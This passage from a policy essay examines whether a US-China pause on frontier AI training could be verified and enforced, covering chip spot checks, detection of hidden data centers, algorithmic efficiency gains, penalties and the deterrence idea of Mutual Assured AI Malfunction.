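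Small factories that wanted a cheaper ingredient seem to have caused the CFC-11 breach, and there is no public evidence that Beijing ordered it. Like bitcoin miners after the 2021 ban, these factories were numerous and easy to overlook. Frontier AI developers are fewer and harder to miss, so the greater danger for a pause is a breach organised by the government itself, like the Soviet weapons program.

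### How far can these cases be trusted?

Six cases are too few to yield a probability. Even if China's four are each counted as a success or a failure, with the test moratorium and the Montreal Protocol as the successes, the range is wide. Someone who began by thinking every rate of compliance equally likely would put the true rate between about 19 and 81 percent, with 90 percent confidence. The earlier examples required a 40 percent chance of compliance if stopping alone was bearable, and 63 percent if the winner could dominate its rivals. Both figures are well inside that range.

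The selection is also biased in both directions. People remember the Soviet weapons program because it was a scandal, while agreements that countries keep attract little attention. But the selection also omits breaches that outsiders never discovered. If a defector had not come forward in 1989, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked much more successful for years longer.

None of these agreements closely resembles a pause on AI training. CFC-11 was an old product with substitutes, and the Phase One deal required China to buy goods rather than stop doing something. Halting nuclear tests is a closer comparison, because scientists use tests to develop better weapons, but China already had the bomb when it stopped testing. A pause would require China to stop before building a technology that the United States hasn't built either, and that some people in both countries expect to be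 decisive.

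## Could a secret breach of a pause be detected, and what would follow?

The earlier agreements suggest that a promise from Beijing would be most useful where others could check it. A pause on AI training is hard to check because a forbidden training run has no distinctive signal like the shock wave of a nuclear test. It gives off heat, but the same chips also give off heat when they are used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are. The owners would resist, since weights, training data and code are an AI company's most valuable secrets, and some data centers do military work.

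Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four checks:

1. The training runs that a developer declares took place as described.
2. Those runs obeyed the rules, for example by staying below the threshold.
3. The data centers that inspectors know about did no other large-scale training.
4. Nobody has a hidden data center.

A country that wanted to cheat would pick whichever of the four checks was easiest to evade, so the system is only about as strong as the weakest one. The first three involve chips in known places and are largely engineering problems, but the fourth also takes espionage and some luck.

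### How could inspectors check the chips they know about?

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, worked out a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. It relies on spot checks:

1. While a chip is training a model, its built-in software occasionally records a snapshot of the weights. The chip can store a short digital fingerprint instead of the weights themselves. The same weights always produce the same fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights.
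2. The developer keeps a transcript of every large training run, with the data, the code, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint. The inspectors rerun short stretches of it to confirm that the declared training really leads from one saved set of weights to the next.

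If a fingerprint matches no transcript, somebody used that chip for training that the developer did not declare. To protect secrets, the two sides could do the reruns on a small computer cluster that both have secured and which releases only a verdict. Baker and colleagues say such clusters still need to be built. They also want better tests for transcripts designed to fool a partial rerun.

Spot checks work because a large run occupies many chips. If a fraction p of the chips took part in forbidden training, and inspectors examine n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the misused chips is

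1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the chips were misused and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misused chip. If only 0.1 percent were misused, they would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that every misused chip still carries a readable record. If only half of them do, checking 300 chips in the 1 percent case gives a 78 percent chance.

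A cheating country cannot gain much by using fewer chips for longer. Suppose China declares a million chips. At peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 50,000 of them for a little over three weeks or 6,300 of them for six months. Inspectors who examined 100 chips a month would have a 99 percent chance of catching the fast run at their next visit and a 98 percent chance of catching the slow one by the time it finished. But the fast run could be over before they arrived, so a pause would need frequent visits as well as large samples.

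Even 100 chips a week would come to only about 5,200 a year, a modest workload for a treaty of this importance.

The difficulty is that chips in use today don't keep such records, and a government with physical possession of a chip has ample opportunity to tamper with it. The closest precedent in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is a line of Nvidia graphics cards from 2021 that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed it down. Miners found ways around the limit, and an intelligence agency would try harder than they did. Nvidia itself also once mistakenly released software that removed the limit.

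Each side would also have to trust chips that the other side designed. Beijing already doubts American ones. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for chips that report their location. Washington would presumably doubt a training record kept by a Huawei chip.

### Which methods work today?

No method is reliable on its own, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle be used for all four checks.

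One layer is security features inside the chips, such as those Shavit's scheme needs. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without either seeing the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

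Two more layers use devices that inspectors could attach to existing equipment, including Chinese chips. Network taps copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. Sensors measure how much power a data center draws, from which inspectors can estimate how much computing it did. If the declared work accounts for only 80 percent of that computing, they can ask about the rest. Nobody has yet built and tested a full system.

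The remaining layers depend on human sources: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think these could be ready in less than a year. It is much harder to say how well they would work.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten detection methods by whether the suspected country has to cooperate. The table combines their assessment with those of the other studies.

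| Method | Ready today? | Needs China's consent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, for large sites | No | Small, buried or disguised sites |
| Espionage | Yes | No | Uncertain success |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Only to protect them inside China | A small, loyal staff may never talk |
| Customs and financial records | Yes | Only for records held in China | Chips made in China cross no border |
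| Interviews with researchers | Yes | Yes | People can lie |
| Inspections of data centers and chip factories | Nearly; governments must first agree on standards | Yes | The host may have time to hide things |
| Power monitoring | Partly; little tested for AI | Yes, unless spies obtain the data | Many factories use as much power |
| Registry of new chips | Largely, because few companies make them | For Chinese-made chips | Chips sold before it began |
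| Network taps and power sensors | No | Yes | Unsolved technical problems |
| Location tracking and training records on chips | No | For Chinese-made chips | Tampering; older chips |

The methods that need no consent can find a large building, but they reveal little about what happens inside it. Inspectors have to enter the building to learn that. The New START arms control treaty offers a precedent, since it let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear bases 18 times a year. But its inspectors mostly counted missiles and warheads, which is easier than judging whether a computer is training a model or running one.

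The outside evaluators that Amodei wants American companies to admit would be another layer that depends on people. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. If Beijing trusted the evaluators, they could tell it a good deal about what Anthropic was doing, and Chinese companies could admit evaluators on the same terms. But an evaluator at Moonshot's offices would learn nothing about a secret government project elsewhere.

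### Could China hide a data center?

Verification is most likely to fail at finding hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they give less attention to this problem than to monitoring known sites.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts. It could fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, but it would need cooling towers or large chillers, which satellites can spot because they look out of place beside a building that small. One program trained to recognise data centers in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

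Those limits apply when nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government does conceal one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Power use would not necessarily reveal the site, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, less than the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

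Even the smaller of these sites would allow a serious breach. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in just under four months, and 100,000 could do it in under two weeks, though real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long. China could therefore break a pause set at that threshold from a site that satellites might miss.

Counting chips puts an upper limit on the size of a hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI can name the companies that own 15.7 million of them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could hardly be larger than that, and would probably be far smaller, because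 the missing chips presumably belong to many owners in many countries.

There is less evidence on how long a secret site would stay hidden. The best time to find one is during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding chips and their heat underwater is possible but much harder than the alternatives. Few companies can make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Once the data center is running on the seabed, it is much harder to detect. Construction on land also attracts attention, because it requires deliveries, workers and a power supply.

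A site that China finished before the pause began would already be past that stage. That is a strong reason to start tracking chips now, whether or not a pause follows. If every new chip goes to a known place, inspectors only have to search for the old ones, which lose value as better chips replace them.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces nearly all the advanced ones, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei's chips are the main exception, because Chinese factories make them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor space and lithography machines, but only if China let them in. Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, but a hidden cluster would need only a small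 part of it.

The chips that Chinese developers rent abroad are less of a worry. They are in third countries, some of which are American allies, and the data centers' owners know who is paying.

A cheat could also split a training run among many small sites. This would defeat satellite monitoring, because the sites might look like ordinary commercial buildings. Shavit's spot checks on declared chips would still work, because a chip keeps its record wherever it is. If the chips were undeclared, each extra site would need staff, power and fast connections, which would increase the chances of a leak. Training across distant sites has also been slow, because the chips must keep exchanging large amounts of data. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that new methods exchange less data, which would make a scattered run more practical.

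### How strict would the limit have to be?

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit the size of training runs, and the lowest limit is a thousandth of the highest. Two would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP, which is probably more than any developer used in 2025. One of these two is *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under his plan, chips would report their use directly to an international agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

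The strictest limit is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what Moonshot is thought to have used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Like a 2023 draft treaty, the agreement borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but it is far more detailed.

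Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This limit makes sense for training, because 16 H100s at peak speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could do a banned run quickly on the largest cluster allowed without monitoring. The limit is less convincing for post-training, which the draft caps at 10^23 FLOP. The same 16 chips could pass that cap in about ten weeks at peak speed, or perhaps six months in practice.

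Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that approves inspections at short notice and needs consensus to act. On its face, that rule would let either government block an inspection of its own sites. The other could still use its own spies and satellites, and would have reason to be suspicious of a refusal, but suspicion would not adequately replace an inspection during a six-month pause.

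Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead and that no government is ready to sign it. They argue that it is worth pursuing despite both drawbacks because they think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A government that only wanted time for safety research might accept a looser limit that was easier to check.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 blog post, proposes that Washington and Beijing limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. Satellites can detect a site that size, and inspectors would not need to know what its chips were doing. Much of the proposal's appeal is that neither side would have to trust the other's chips. But one gigawatt can run roughly 770,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a day and a half at peak speed. The cap would be more a slowdown than a pause,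 because it would slow the growth of computing power but let developers keep training with what they already have.

### Would the limit survive better algorithms?

Any fixed limit weakens with time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 50,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about 18 months, and satellites start to miss sites of that size. In three and a half years, it would need 1,000 chips, housed in a building that would look like a hospital.

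Progress is sometimes sudden. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. A similar discovery during a pause could make the agreed threshold nearly useless within months, and a country that made it in secret would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot hold back a given capability forever. They think it can provide time to study the newest models and prepare defenses before others can build the same thing cheaply. A pause of six months or a year fits that purpose better than one meant to last decades.

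Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Much post-training now consists of having a model attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. The attempts look a lot like normal use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests three ways to keep data centers serving customers while preventing this:

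- The chips have to prove that they spend more than 95 percent of their computation on approved work.
- Inspectors have the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, so that newly trained weights don't survive.
- Inspectors recompute the chips' outputs to make sure that almost no hidden data leaves with them.

The post estimates that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that got around any of these measures, unless AI made research much faster. This estimate is a guess, and the exception now matters because, according to Amodei, AI is speeding up its own development. If AI doubled how fast training becomes more efficient, the times above would halve, and after about nine months satellites would start to miss runs equivalent to one that takes 50,000 chips today.

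A threshold on training does not prevent this research. During the pause, developers could run thousands of copies of their existing models to look for better algorithms, then use what they found once it ended. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before AI could substantially automate AI research, because afterwards the rules would have to cover running models as well as training them. If Amodei is right, developers are already reaching that point, and a pause in 2027 would need these more intrusive rules.

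Their draft does ban research that makes training more efficient, and would check compliance mainly through researchers. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could interview some of these researchers, track where they work, and offer whistleblowers asylum and money. Small projects would still be hard to find, because a few people can develop a new algorithm on common hardware.

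Automation would make insiders less likely to expose a secret project, because fewer people would need to work on it. Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2 lists 168 contributors. If each person on a secret project of that size had a one in 200 chance of reporting it in a given year, the formula for spot checks gives a 57 percent chance that at least one would. If AI agents did most of the work and the project needed only 20 people, the chance would be about 10 percent. The one in 200 figure is invented, and it may well be too high for a closed state that picks its staff for loyalty. The Soviet Union kept a far larger biological weapons program mostly secret for years.

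### What could other governments do about a breach?

The first sign of a breach would probably be ambiguous, such as an unexplained power reading or a report from a single defector. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments respond in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, demanding closer monitoring, having the suspected data center shut down temporarily, and finally imposing partial penalties. This lowers the risk of ending a pause over a mistake. But every step takes time, and a cheating government would try to prolong each one.

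It may also be unclear who is to blame for a breach, since a Chinese company could break the rules without the government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose that governments report any violation on their own territory. A government that stayed silent about a large training run would then look complicit.

If the breach were confirmed, the simplest response would be to resume training. The United States could do that without anyone's permission, and American developers' lead would have shrunk by at most the time that passed before the breach was discovered. The threat of resuming should deter a Chinese government that prefers a mutual pause to a race, but it would do little to deter one that prefers to race and joined the pause only to get ahead.

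Further penalties could include sanctions, tighter chip controls and, if the treaty shared AI's benefits, the loss of China's share. How large they must be depends on how likely the cheat is to get caught. Suppose that cheating brings a gain g if nobody discovers it in time and a loss s if somebody does. Cheating then stops paying when the chance of detection is above

g/(g + s)

If the penalty for a breach is as large as the gain, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance has to be above 90 percent. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would value the gain so highly that no trade sanction could match it. It would be much easier to deter a government that saw AI mainly as a way to improve its factories.

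Chip controls would be a strong penalty only if Washington had relaxed them in return for China's agreement, and restoring them would not remove the chips China had already bought. Scher and colleagues admit a related weakness in their treaty, which lets countries keep their chips, so a government that openly abandoned it could start training soon afterwards. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay training by a decade or more, but would also take away most of the AI that people already use.

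Penalties would not undo the breach either. A model's weights take up very little space, so inspectors could not be sure that China had deleted every copy. They would have a better chance of limiting how China used the model, because running it at scale takes many chips.

The remaining response is force. Eric Schmidt, who had opposed the 2023 pause because he thought it would benefit China, argues with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a great power would disable a rival's AI project before letting it produce a vastly superior AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to sabotage any attempt at superintelligence, first through covert operations and cyberattacks, and only as a last resort through physical attacks on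 data centers.

States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's program and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. It adds that MAIM would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and had the means to disrupt it. MAIM depends on detection almost as much as a treaty does, because a government could not sabotage a data center it could not find.

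The main objection to MAIM is that it invites escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance and stronger defenses may make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. Some of the defenses that would protect American companies' weights from Chinese spies would also keep out Chinese saboteurs, leaving Beijing with only the more violent options. The same would be true of Chinese companies and Washington.

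The threat may also be hard to believe. To carry it out, an American president would have to order an attack on a nuclear-armed country, perhaps on evidence as weak as unusual electricity use and a defector's word. Chinese leaders might reasonably expect that no president would give the order. If they were wrong, the two countries could be at war over a model that nobody had yet shown to be dangerous.
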